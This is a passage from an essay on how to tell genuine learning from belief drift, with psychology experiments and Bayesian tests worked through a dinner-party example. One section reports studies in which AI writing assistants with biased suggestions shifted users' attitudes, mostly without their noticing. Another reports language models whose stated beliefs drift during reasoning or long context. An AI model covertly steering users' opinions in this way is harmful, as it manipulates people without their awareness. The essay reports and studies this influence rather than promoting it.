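In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) misled people about their own survey answers and asked them again a week later to see whether any changes in opinion lasted. The results cover 140 people in one experiment and 232 in a second, mostly young adults, who rated twelve political statements on a tablet. The experimenter then went over four of the ratings with each person, including two that the tablet had moved to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only read out where they stood, while the other half also explained why.

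In both experiments, people corrected about half of the altered answers. They were more likely to correct an answer if they had been confident about it, and in the second experiment people who did well on a short test of careful reasoning also caught more. Being involved in politics made no clear difference. People in these experiments tended to miss changes to mild opinions like Ruth's opinion of Colin.

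Minutes later, everyone rated the statements again on paper. People's opinions had barely moved where they had corrected the false answer, but had shifted towards it by about 21 points more, on a 100-point scale, where they had let it stand. A week later, the difference was still about 13 points. By then, 41% of the false answers that people had accepted in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side from the person's original opinion, compared with 12% and 17% of the answers that the tablet had not changed.

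Someone might let a false answer stand out of politeness towards the experimenter. Politeness less plausibly explains what she writes on a fresh form a week later, though she may want to look consistent. However, the effect doesn't always last. Taya, Gupta and colleagues found in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014) that people came to prefer the faces that experimenters had falsely presented as their choice, but Strandberg and colleagues note that this preference had disappeared after a week.

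One result raises a problem for the explicit-reasons rule. Among people who failed to correct an answer, those who had explained the false opinion moved towards it by about 10 points more than those who had only read it out. Explaining an answer that wasn't theirs seems to have moved them further towards it.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, though. People who had to explain themselves also corrected somewhat more of the altered answers (53% against 44% in the first experiment, and 56% against 46% in the second), so the answers they let stand may already have been different. Across all the altered answers, corrected or not, explaining added only about 3 points to the shift, which could be chance. Having to give reasons may help some people notice an altered answer but make others more committed to it.

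All these experiments involve a deception that Ruth is unlikely to meet, since nobody at dinner can paste a different answer over the one she gave. But people often tell a listener what she herself thinks, sometimes wrongly, and she has only her memory to check the claim against.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People can also adopt an opinion by writing it in words someone else suggests. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had people write with an AI system whose suggestions favoured one side of an issue. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that the writers' own opinions shifted, and that most of them didn't notice the bias or realise it was influencing them. Repeating the experiment with a different topic also swayed people. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that writing this way "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded", because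 people feel they are expressing their own thoughts with some help.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people. *Science Advances* published the final version in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Participants wrote about a public issue while an AI assistant suggested sentence completions that always favoured the same side. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes were closer to the assistant's position, and most had been unaware of the bias. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions moved people of all political leanings more than ready-written arguments did.

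The researchers also warned some people about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning prevented the shift. This suggests that knowing such influence exists may not be enough to protect someone from it, so Ruth could read about every experiment in this section and still come home at 50%.

Warnings may work better when the persuasion is open. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue them out of an economic misconception. ChatGPT persuaded them less if they had first heard that its training data favoured the other political party. These participants had an opponent to resist, whereas someone who accepts a suggested ending to a sentence may not feel that there is anybody to argue with.

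If Ruth, a dinner guest, tells her sister the next day that Colin is "a bit slippery", she is finishing her own sentence with her host's words. We can only guess whether this affects her as much as the suggestions affected the writers, since speaking and writing may differ. The finding that most writers were unaware of the bias in the suggestions also doesn't show how many could have said that their views had changed, because a person can miss the bias and still notice the change.

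### Keeping a record, and asking someone else

The experimenters could see these changes because they had written down what people thought beforehand. Ruth can do the same by writing "Colin dishonest: 20%" before the dinner, along with her reasons, for example that she has worked beside him for years and once saw him return an overpayment nobody else had spotted. Afterwards, before looking at the note, she would write down her new figure and what she thinks the old one was.

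This second guess is worth making. If Ruth writes that she started at 40% and the note records 20%, she learns that she moved 30 points and had forgotten 20 of them. She can then list what she has learned since she wrote the note. The hotel bill justifies a rise to about 33%, and she has to explain the remaining 17 points or so or give them up.

Recording the grounds for a belief matters as much as recording the number. In the Swedish experiments, people read what seemed to be a record of their own opinions and accepted many false answers as theirs, perhaps because a mark on a scale is easy to reinterpret. Ruth would probably find it harder to read a sentence about the overpayment and believe that she had always distrusted Colin. The sentence also helps protect her from changing her mind without new information. An evening of stories about fraud could make her forget the overpayment, which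 counts in Colin's favour, and she would think worse of him as a result.

Ruth can't write down everything she believes before she goes out, and she couldn't have known that Colin would come up. She could keep notes on a few people and questions that matter to her, especially where someone she talks to has a stake in her opinion. For the rest, she can look for records she made by accident, such as a message from last month in which she suggested Colin for the holiday fund. Writing down her reasons for a view may also make her more attached to it. Strandberg and colleagues cite research by Barden and Tormala (2014), in which people who gave more arguments for a cause came to favour it more strongly. Ruth could reduce that risk by adding the best case against her view, and by treating the note as evidence of what she thought, not of what she should think now.

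Comparing opinions before and after is a well-supported way to measure change, since nearly every result above depends on it. The experiments described here did not test whether it protects people who do it for themselves. Wolfe and Williams let students take notes on the text but didn't ask them to record their own beliefs. The nearest evidence is that people in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments who corrected a false answer hardly moved towards it. But they had also been more confident to begin with, so noticing the error may not be what protected them. Even with a perfect record, Ruth would know only that her beliefs had changed. She would need further tests on a series of such records to say whether the changes look like learning.

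Ruth could also ask her sister, who wasn't at the dinner. Her sister never heard the stories about the treasurer and the builder, so they can't have affected her memory of what Ruth used to say about Colin. None of these experiments tested this either, and her sister's memory is also fallible. Ruth should ask before describing the evening, because otherwise her sister may repeat the host's case and Ruth may mistake it for an independent opinion.

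An outsider may also notice things that Ruth would never think to write down. Ruth's note of 20% doesn't record that she has started to feel uneasy when Colin's name appears in her inbox, but her sister might notice that she has stopped telling funny stories about him.

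## Can a record of probabilities tell learning from drift?

Either an accountant's report or a run of stories about fraud could have moved Ruth from 20% to 50%, and her two notes would look the same. To tell learning from drift, she needs to know how a learner's credences should change over time.

### What a person can expect to believe later

A person who updates by Bayes' rule can't expect, on average, to change her mind in a particular direction. Her credence today must equal the average of the credences she might hold after the evidence comes in, weighted by how likely she is to end up with each. If H is the claim and E is a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up, then

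P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

where P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. This result goes by the name "conservation of expected evidence". The colleague whose free opinion helped Ruth decide about the holiday fund is an example. He had a 32% chance of raising her credence that Colin is dishonest to 50%, and a 68% chance of lowering it to about 6%. The weighted average is 20%, which is where she started.

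So if Ruth expects that, on average, she will think worse of Colin after a dinner, either she already has grounds to think worse of him and should do so now, or she expects the dinner to change her opinion through something other than evidence.

The rule is about the average expected change in a belief, but people often misstate it as a rule about the likely direction of change. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of a scientific law that one mostly believes already. A counterexample would destroy the belief, but one will probably find none and become slightly more confident. Similarly, suppose the firm is about to audit Colin, and its audits catch half of all dishonest employees and never accuse an honest one. Ruth's credence that he is dishonest has a 10% chance of jumping to 100% and a 90% chance of falling to about 11%. She can be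 90% sure that the audit will improve her opinion of Colin, and this is no warning sign, because the possible jump is large enough to balance the more likely fall.

The rule also implies that not hearing a story should count as evidence. On the earlier figures, if the host had a one in a hundred chance of telling the hotel bill story when it was false, hearing it should raise Ruth's credence from 20% to 32%, and an evening without it should lower her credence to about 18%. Few people would notice the absence of a story about a hotel bill. If Ruth updates only when the host tells it, her credence will rise by an average of 1.6 points per dinner. She will drift while following the explicit-reasons rule, because she will have a good reason for every change she makes.

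Ruth knows before the barrister speaks that the case against Colin will sound good. The essay's advice is to update only on how the evidence compares with what one would expect from a speaker who chose what to present. So if the barrister's case is weaker than she expected, she should think better of Colin, even if everything the barrister said was against him.

### Deferring to a later self

Conservation of expected evidence applies to people who will update correctly. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger principle in *Belief and the Will* (1984), which he called Reflection. If P₀ is a person's credence now and P₁ is her credence at some later time, then

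P₀(H | P₁(H) = x) = x

In other words, on the supposition that she will later have credence *x* in a claim, her credence in it now should also be *x*. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* describes this as treating one's future self as an expert. Her credence now should therefore equal the credence she expects to have later.

Van Fraassen argued for the principle with bets. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance that Colin is dishonest, and is certain that she will put it at 50% when she comes home from dinner. Before dinner she would accept 20 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Colin is dishonest. After dinner she would buy it back for 50 cents. She would then have lost 30 cents whether or not Colin is dishonest, and a bookmaker could have planned both trades in advance.

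The argument seems to be wrong about why Ruth loses. She loses because the dinner will make her update badly, and a bookmaker who knew about the fraud stories could have taken her 30 cents even if she hadn't seen it coming. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) similarly concludes that someone who violates Reflection but updates by the standard rule need not face a sure loss unless we make dubious assumptions about her infallibility, while anyone who updates by a different rule can face one without those assumptions.

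In some cases, a person clearly ought to violate Reflection. David Christensen (1991) imagined a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Suppose someone has just swallowed it and knows that in an hour she will be 99% sure that she can fly. Under Reflection, she should be 99% sure now, but she ought to remain as sure as ever that she can't. William Talbott's example from the same year involves ordinary forgetting. He knows what he had for dinner tonight, and he also knows that in a year he will have forgotten. If he had spaghetti, and he eats spaghetti one night in ten, his credence a year from now that he ate it tonight will be about 10%, but that gives him no reason to doubt it tonight.

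Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of his critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disturb his judgement. He answered with a more general account of opinion that did not depend on bets. The critics' examples are more useful to Ruth than the Reflection principle, because they show which later selves she shouldn't trust. The principle holds for someone who is sure that she will update correctly on true evidence and forget nothing. If it fails for Ruth, she must doubt at least one of those things.

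This gives "unendorsed" a formal meaning. A change to credence *x* is unendorsed if the earlier self would not defer to the later one, so that P₀(H | P₁(H) = x) is not *x*. But the condition must also include how the credence changed. If Ruth had supposed before the dinner only that she would come home with a credence of 50%, she would probably have assumed that she was going to learn something serious, and she would have deferred. She must also suppose that the change came from a hotel bill, some stories about a treasurer and a builder, and a polite remark of her own. Given all that, her earlier credence would be about 33%, and she disowns the part of the change between 33% and 50%. If she also supposes that the host knew Colin had promptly repaid the money but didn't mention it, her earlier credence goes back to about 20%, and she disowns the whole change.

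The formal version shares the weaknesses of the working test. If Ruth believed in handwriting analysis, she would defer to a later self who had studied Colin's signature. She also can't apply the formal version from the notes alone, because they record only the two credences, not what happened in between.

### Movement and uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin present a test that needs only a person's recorded probabilities. If her credence moves a lot, she should on average become much more certain, and vice versa.

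The test compares movement with uncertainty reduction. Movement, M, is the sum of the squared changes in credence. Uncertainty at any moment is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the credence. It is highest, at 0.25, when *p* is 0.5, and zero when a person is certain either way. Uncertainty reduction, R, is the starting uncertainty minus the final uncertainty. If a person starts with the right credence and updates correctly, M − R averages zero over many records, whatever kind of evidence she receives.

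Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this, in a 2019 working version of the paper, with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and wonders whether both will be heads. She starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, so M is 0.25², or 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50%, and the second toss moves her to 0% or 100%, so M is 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so M averages 3/16. Her uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 3/16, and always ends at zero.

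The proof is short. For a single step from *p* to *q*, a little algebra turns M − R into

(2p − 1)(p − q)

By conservation of expected evidence, the average of *q* is *p*, so the average of this product is zero. The formula also shows that M − R is positive when credences tend to move back towards 50% and negative when they tend to move away from it.

Suppose Ruth's credence that Colin is honest climbs from 0.5 to 0.9 in eight equal steps. Each step is 0.05, so M is 8 × 0.0025, or 0.02. R is 0.25 − 0.09, or 0.16, and M − R is −0.14. She has become much more certain with very little movement. If many of her records looked like this, she might be reading new evidence as support for what she already thought, or giving too little weight to each new piece.

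Now suppose her credence goes 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5. Each of the four changes is 0.2, so M is 4 × 0.04, or 0.16. She ends as uncertain as she began, so R is 0 and M − R is +0.16. Many records like this would suggest that she overreacts to whatever she heard last, or forgets what she heard before it.

Neither record alone proves anything, because a perfect Bayesian could easily produce either. Suppose the firm audits Colin every month for eight months. Each clean audit raises Ruth's credence that he is honest by 0.05, and a single irregularity would take it to zero. She has five chances in nine of seeing eight clean audits and recording the steady climb. In the other four, an audit finds an irregularity and her credence falls to zero, which usually makes M larger than R and brings the average difference between them back to zero. If eight dinners with an admirer of Colin's had each raised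 her credence by 0.05, with no possibility of a collapse, her record would show the same steady climb.

The swings can also come from ordinary learning. If Ruth starts at 50% and hears four independent opinions about Colin, each with a 70% chance of being right, she will be back at 50% after the second and again after the fourth in about 18% of cases. In some of those cases, her probability will fall to 30% where it rose to 70% in the example.

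Augenblick and Rabin show that a single record can be strong evidence against a forecaster if it contains enough movement. A correct Bayesian who starts at 50% and follows the question until the answer is known has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07. Ruth would have to swing by 20 points 52 times to exceed that. There is no corresponding lower limit, so a single smooth climb, however suspicious, can never be strong evidence against her.

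### What the test misses

With many records, one can test whether the average of M − R differs from zero by more than chance would explain. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin require total movement of at least 3 across all the records. A question that starts at 20% and ends in certainty adds 0.16 to that total on average, so Ruth would need about nineteen questions like the one about Colin, each followed until she learned the truth.

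Even then she would probably learn little. In one of their simulations, people multiplied their odds by about 3.7 when the evidence justified multiplying them by 3. With 10 records per test, the test detected this overreaction only 10% of the time, compared with a 5% false alarm rate for people with no bias. The detection rate rose to 23% with 30 records and 62% with 100. The rival tests in the comparison all did worse, but few people keep 100 complete records of their opinions.

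The test also assumes that the person's initial probabilities were well calibrated. Suppose Ruth gives 90% to each of a set of claims, of which only 70% are true, and then learns and accepts the truth about each. Her average M is 0.25, while R is 0.09. She appears to overreact to evidence, but her only mistake was being overconfident at the start.

The test is also poor at detecting a steady push in one direction, which is a more serious weakness for anyone worried about persuasive friends. Here is what happens if a series of dinners moves Ruth three points at a time towards thinking Colin dishonest.

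| Drift | M | R | M − R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 50% in ten dinners | 0.009 | −0.09 | +0.099 |
| 50% to 80% in ten dinners | 0.009 | 0.09 | −0.081 |
| 20% to 80% in twenty dinners | 0.018 | 0 | +0.018 |

The same push counts as too much movement below 50% and too little above it, and the two nearly cancel over the whole sixty points. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting this kind of drift. They also note that their test can't detect an error in a single step from exactly 50%. If everyone in a large group moved from 50% to 75%, M and R would be equal, even though no group of correct Bayesians could expect to move that way.

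A simpler calculation would serve Ruth better. She can note her credence on several questions before and after each evening with the host, count moves towards his opinion as positive and moves away from it as negative, and take the average. If her opinions were about right to begin with and she has been judging what he says correctly, the average should be close to zero. She needs a fair number of evenings, because one large move away from his opinion can balance several small moves towards it. But if thirty evenings have each moved her three points towards the host and none has moved her back, she has good reason to think either her starting opinions were wrong or his company is affecting her judgement.

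No calculation on credences can protect Ruth from well-made false evidence. If the host forges an expense report and she updates on it as she should on a real one, her record will look like that of someone who is learning. Augenblick and Rabin's test will pass anyone whose credences would be right for some stream of evidence, even if it isn't the stream she thinks she is seeing. It also passes someone who ignores all the evidence, since her M and R are both zero. Once the truth is known, adding it to the end of each record exposes many of these people, but Ruth may never find out the truth about Colin.

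### Measurements on people and on language models

Augenblick and Rabin tried the test on 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 political events around the world between 2011 and 2014, updating their probabilities as news came in. Their probabilities moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Careless reporting could explain some of the excess, because random errors add movement. But to explain all of it, a forecaster who really believed 50% would typically have to misreport by about 13 points, which Augenblick and Rabin find implausible. People who moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second half, so excess movement seems to be partly a stable trait.

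These volunteers chose to forecast and had news to react to, so Ruth may not resemble them. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) fits her evening better. It reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most of what people hear about a colleague over dinner is weak evidence, so Ruth is probably more likely to overreact to it than to underreact.

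Researchers have made similar measurements on AI language models, which will state a probability as often as anyone asks. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, checked whether a model's starting belief predicts how the belief will change as the model reasons. They fitted the line

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief

and used the slope, β₁, as the score. For a correct Bayesian it should be zero. A positive slope means that claims the model already favoured tend to gain more as it reasons. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject in which a model reasoned step by step on its own. On questions of value, taken from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, it averaged about 0.10. A starting belief 10 points higher therefore went with a change about one point more favourable at each step of reasoning. Instructions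 to think critically made little difference overall. On forecasting questions, higher scores went with worse predictions.

These scores depend on a second model's estimates, made from the text, of how strongly the first model believed the claim, though the estimates agreed fairly well with those of two human readers. A positive score could also reflect a poor starting point, because a model whose first answers were too cautious would be right to become more confident as it reasoned. On the forecasting questions, higher scores went with worse predictions, which is some evidence against that explanation, but nobody can check it for questions of value.

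*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers before and after long exchanges or long reading. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions after ten rounds of debate with another model. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions after reading books and other texts by political writers. Like Ruth's two notes, these figures show that the answers changed, but not whether the change was learning or drift. Some of the debates may have contained good arguments, and a model that never changed its answers would not obviously be better.

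Geng and colleagues also blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each political question, up to 200 of them, and had two of the models read the rest. If the models had been learning from what the texts said about, for example, gun control, this should have reduced the shifts, but they did not consistently shrink. Geng and colleagues conclude that the general framing of the texts had more effect than any particular information in them. This is only weak evidence of drift, because similarity of meaning is a crude guide to relevance, and a long book may contain arguments that bear on a question without mentioning it. But it comes from changing what the models read, and a record of credences can't replace that kind of test. Ruth can't repeat the dinner without the treasurer and the builder. She can only try to work out what she would have thought if the host had mentioned the hotel bill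 and then changed the subject.

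## Does influence get past a demand for reasons?

Suppose Ruth follows the explicit-reasons rule all evening. Each time the host makes a claim about Colin, she asks what supports it and how strongly. The host could still change her opinion through something she never considers as a claim, or by making a good reason look stronger than it is. Ruth reached 33% by judging that a double claim is twice as likely from a dishonest colleague as from a careless one. If the fraud stories lead her to judge it four times as likely, she will reach 50% while following the rule, and will give the hotel bill as her reason.

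Psychologists have studied several processes that might let influence get past a demand for reasons. Other laboratories repeated some of the famous experiments and didn't get the same results, so Ruth has much more to fear from some of these processes than from others.

### Hearing it again

Over dinner the host says three times that Colin is careless with money. He offers nothing new after the first time, so the rule gives Ruth no reason to think worse of Colin than she did then. But people tend to find a statement truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people read a list of true and false statements and rate how interesting each one is. Later they judge a longer list, and they are more likely to call a statement true if they have already read it. The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to take in,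 and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. That may generally work, but it misleads people when the repetition all comes from one person.

Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) that repetition made statements seem truer even when they contradicted what people knew. Psychologists had long assumed that the effect would vanish when people knew the right answer, so that hearing that the Atlantic is the largest ocean wouldn't persuade anyone who knew that the Pacific is larger. The 2015 study checked what people knew only after the repetition, which might itself have affected their answers. Fazio checked it beforehand in *Repetition Increases Perceived Truth Even for Known Falsehoods* (2020) and found the effect again.

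Fazio and colleagues proposed that people go by ease first, and search their memory only if a statement doesn't feel easy. The alternative is that they search their memory first. Let K be the chance that someone retrieves the right answer, F the chance that the statement feels easy enough to accept, and G the chance that she says "true" when she has to guess. Her chance of calling a false statement true is then

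memory first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose she has an 80% chance of recalling the truth and, if she has to guess, a 50% chance of guessing that the falsehood is true. Suppose also that repetition raises the chance that she accepts the falsehood because it feels easy to process from 10% to 20%. If she consults her memory first, repetition raises her overall chance of accepting the falsehood from 11% to 12%. If she relies on ease first, that overall chance rises from 19% to 28%.

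*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) makes a good case for the memory-first model. A corrected version of that model explained seven earlier sets of results about as well as the ease-first model did. In a new experiment, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and implausible ones. Repetition had an effect of 0.37 standard deviations on the true statements, 0.25 on the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on the implausible ones, and the memory-first model fitted this pattern much better than the ease-first model did. But repetition still had an effect on the implausible falsehoods. In a second experiment, 126 students saw a hint before each statement. Helpful hints made them far more accurate but did not reduce the effect of repetition.

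All these effects are fairly small. Someone who ticks "true" in a laboratory may also be giving her best guess because the experimenter asked for one, and might not act on it. But Ruth knows much less about Colin's finances than most people know about oceans, so her knowledge protects her less.

Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017), in *Unveiling the Truth*, warned people about the effect and asked them to resist it, which made it smaller but did not remove it. Asking whether a statement is true when first encountering it seems to work better. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, had people rate statements for truth instead of interest at the first reading, and this prevented the later effect when they knew enough to judge. That supports the explicit-reasons rule, provided Ruth applies it at the table rather than later. She can judge the host's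 remark when he first makes it because she has seen Colin handle money at work, but she couldn't do the same with a remark about Colin's previous job.

Repetition can also hide where a claim came from. The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories* describes a study in which people came to think they had known the repeated statements before the experiment. If that happens to Ruth, she might treat "Colin is careless with money" as a fact when she judges the hotel bill the next day. The rule wouldn't stop this, because she would think she was remembering something she had always known.

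### Colin in bad company

The host kept mentioning Colin alongside a crooked treasurer and a crooked builder. People tend to like a thing less when they repeatedly encounter it with things they dislike, an effect psychologists call evaluative conditioning. *Evaluative Conditioning in Humans* (Hofmann et al., 2010) combined the results of many experiments and found an average effect of about half a standard deviation. The rule would be weakest if conditioning worked on people who never noticed the pairings, since they couldn't ask whether the pairings were a reason for anything.

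The best-known evidence that influence gets past a demand for reasons comes from a 2001 study by Michael Olson and Russell Fazio. People watched a stream of images for particular targets. During the stream, one cartoon character repeatedly appeared with pleasant words and pictures, and another with unpleasant ones. People came to prefer the character paired with the pleasant ones, including people who seemed not to have noticed the pairings.

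Tal Moran and colleagues repeated this with 1,478 adults in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task* (2021). They found a small effect after excluding everyone who counted as aware by the original criterion, but no effect with any of three other criteria. The criterion matters because a few aware people wrongly classed as unaware can make a whole group look unconsciously influenced. Suppose conditioning works only on people who notice the pairings, and shifts their liking by 0.4 standard deviations. If one in five of the participants classed as unaware had noticed, the group would show an average shift of 0.08 standard deviations. Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues reanalyzed the same data in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task?* (2022) and also called the evidence for unaware conditioning weak.

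If conditioning mostly requires awareness of the pairing, Ruth has a chance to notice that Colin's name only comes up next to criminals, and to ask the host what he means by it. But she could notice the pairing without noticing its effect on her. Most people whose feelings changed in conditioning experiments could have said which things were paired. If she ends up slightly disliking Colin, the rule doesn't cover that dislike, just as it doesn't cover her unease at seeing his name.

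The stories might also have worked without any link to Colin, just by putting dishonesty in Ruth's mind. This would be priming, in which something a person has recently encountered affects what she does or thinks next. In the most famous example, John Bargh and colleagues reported in 1996 that students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences that contained words associated with old age. In *Behavioral Priming* (2012), Doyen, Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 people and automatic timing, and found no difference in walking speed. In a second experiment, participants walked more slowly only when the experimenters expected them to.

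A 1979 study by Srull and Wyer is closer to the dinner. People unscrambled sentences, then read about a man whose behaviour was ambiguous. Those who had unscrambled many sentences about hostile acts rated him as more hostile than those who had unscrambled few. McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018) repeated the study in more than twenty laboratories, with over 7,000 people, and found a difference in hostility ratings of about a tenth of a point on a scale from 0 to 10.

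So a few stories about thieves probably couldn't raise Ruth's estimate by 17 points merely by making her think about theft. If they did, she more likely took them as a hint about Colin, or they changed how she interpreted the hotel bill.

### Saying it oneself

Ruth told the host that she supposed Colin was a bit slippery, even though she doubted it. Salamon and Rayhawk think such a remark can become a belief because people form a picture of themselves partly from what they remember saying and doing. Nobody forced Ruth to agree, so she may later remember agreeing, forget why, and conclude that she must have meant it. In one of the essay's examples, a newly promoted manager who wants her staff to follow her rules tells them that following rules is for the best, and she ends up believing in rules generally.

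The essay relies on an experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), who paid students to tell the next participant that some very dull tasks had been interesting. On a scale from −5 to +5, students paid $20 later rated the tasks at −0.05 for enjoyment, while those paid only $1 rated them at +1.35. Students who hadn't told the lie rated them at −0.45. Students paid $20 can explain the lie by the money. According to self-perception theory, those paid $1 may conclude from their own words that they must have enjoyed the tasks. Cognitive dissonance theory says instead that they may come to like the tasks because they are uncomfortable about having lied for so little.

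Salamon and Rayhawk found another experiment more unsettling. In 1966 Freedman and Fraser reported that fewer than one in five householders agreed to put a large, ugly "Drive Safely" sign in their front yards when this was the first request. Among people who had accepted a three-inch version two weeks earlier, 76% agreed. Nearly half agreed even if they had only signed a harmless petition on a different subject. Later results for this foot-in-the-door effect were much weaker. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman et al., 1983) found that nearly half of the studies it reviewed showed no effect or the opposite effect. These studies also measured what people agreed to do, and a person can agree to a sign without changing his mind about road safety.

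*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) is the best modern test of the idea behind the $1 experiment. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 people. In most laboratories, students read that their university might raise its fees, and some then had up to five minutes to write arguments for the increase. An experimenter reminded half of these writers that they were free to refuse, and simply told the other half to begin. A third group wrote about other policies. If dissonance theory is right about choice, the students who felt free to refuse should have changed their minds most, because they couldn't blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

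| | How free they felt to refuse (1 to 9) | Change in support for the policy (9-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote in favour after a reminder that they could refuse | 6.50 | +1.00 |
| Wrote in favour on instruction | 4.44 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies after the same reminder | 6.91 | +0.47 |

The reminder made people feel freer but didn't change their attitudes. Writing the arguments raised their support by about half a point compared with writing about something else. Vaidis and colleagues had modelled their test on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which found a very large effect of choice (2.4 standard deviations) with ten people in each group.

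Defenders of the theory objected that students in the second row still felt moderately free, so they may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that nine earlier studies had found even more felt freedom in the equivalent group and were still presented as support for the theory. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that, among students who wrote in favour of higher fees, those who felt freer changed their minds more. But a student firmly against higher fees might both resent the task and keep the same view, whether or not dissonance plays a part. Sleegers and colleagues also listed about a hundred earlier studies, most of which had fewer than 25 people per group. They agree that one failed replication doesn't refute dissonance theory. But it leaves much less reason to trust this way of demonstrating it.

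The simplest explanation for the half-point is that the students persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments. They reported feeling more conflicted than the third group, as dissonance theory would predict. But among students who wrote in favour after the reminder, the most conflicted ended up less favourable to the policy, the reverse of what one would expect if they had changed their minds to relieve the discomfort. The experimenters measured attitudes straight after the writing, so the results don't show how long the change lasted.

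If this is right, Ruth risked little by murmuring "I suppose so", because she offered no argument. She would risk more if she joined in to be sociable and offered a reason, such as that Colin always books the expensive hotel.

Salamon and Rayhawk list many possible remedies, without quite recommending them. A person can avoid petitions and other speech under social pressure, or say only things she wouldn't mind continuing to believe. She can tell people in advance that she often changes her mind, so that taking something back won't embarrass her. She can list the strongest pressures on her opinions and distrust the views they favour. If she and an equally sensible friend always finish their discussions as far apart as they began, she can ask whether she is just defending what she said before.

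Their most memorable suggestion is to "treat $1 like a gun", which means regarding anything said under slight pressure as if it had been said at gunpoint. Ruth would tell herself that her remark about Colin showed only that she was a guest. The results from the 39 laboratories cast some doubt on this remedy. Students who wrote on instruction had an obvious excuse, yet they changed their minds as much as the others. So knowing that she spoke under pressure may not protect Ruth, and she would be safer not supplying arguments she doesn't believe. In the 2021 note that warned readers about the priming studies, the writer added that many of the strategies still seemed useful in practice, but that the studies shouldn't be taken as evidence for this.

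### Believing in order to understand

In *How Mental Systems Believe* (1991), Daniel Gilbert sided with Spinoza, who thought that understanding a statement already involves accepting it, against Descartes, who thought that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to accept it. If Gilbert is right, this is worse for the rule than anything above, because Ruth can't withhold belief from the host's claims while she examines the reasons for them. She believes each claim as soon as she understands it, and the rule only helps her to stop believing it. That takes effort, which she may not make if she is distracted.

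Gilbert, Krull and Malone tested this in 1990 by teaching people the supposed meanings of foreign words. After each definition, the word "true" or "false" appeared, and sometimes a tone interrupted people as they took this in. They later recognised 55% of the false definitions as false when they had not been interrupted, but only 35% when they had. Interruptions did not harm their memory of the true definitions, which suggests that people treated a statement as true by default when they had no time to process it.

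A later experiment resembles Ruth's evening more closely. In *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone had people read crime reports and recommend prison sentences. Red print marked some of the statements as false. Some readers got false statements that made the crime sound worse, and others got false statements that made it sound less serious. Readers who could concentrate recommended about seven years in the first group and six in the second. Readers who had to watch for certain digits at the same time recommended about eleven years in the first group and six in the second.

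Other psychologists have since found exceptions. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, pointed out that learning a statement is false often gives a person nothing to remember. Learning that a word doesn't mean "star" doesn't tell them what it does mean, whereas learning that a man doesn't own a television tells them something unusual about him. When the experimenters used statements that were informative when false, interruptions no longer made people treat them as true. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009), in *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read*, found that people who already knew about a subject could quickly reject false statements about it, even when distracted.

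Gilbert's claim is therefore probably too general. Ruth can keep an open mind about a statement if she knows something about the matter, or if it would be interesting for the statement to be false. She is more at risk of believing a false statement when neither is true and she is busy. Suppose the host says that Colin once lost a client's deposit, then corrects himself and says it was somebody else. If Ruth was reaching for the wine at that moment, she may go home believing that Colin lost the deposit, and she could give that as her reason for thinking worse of him.

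### Correcting for a known influence

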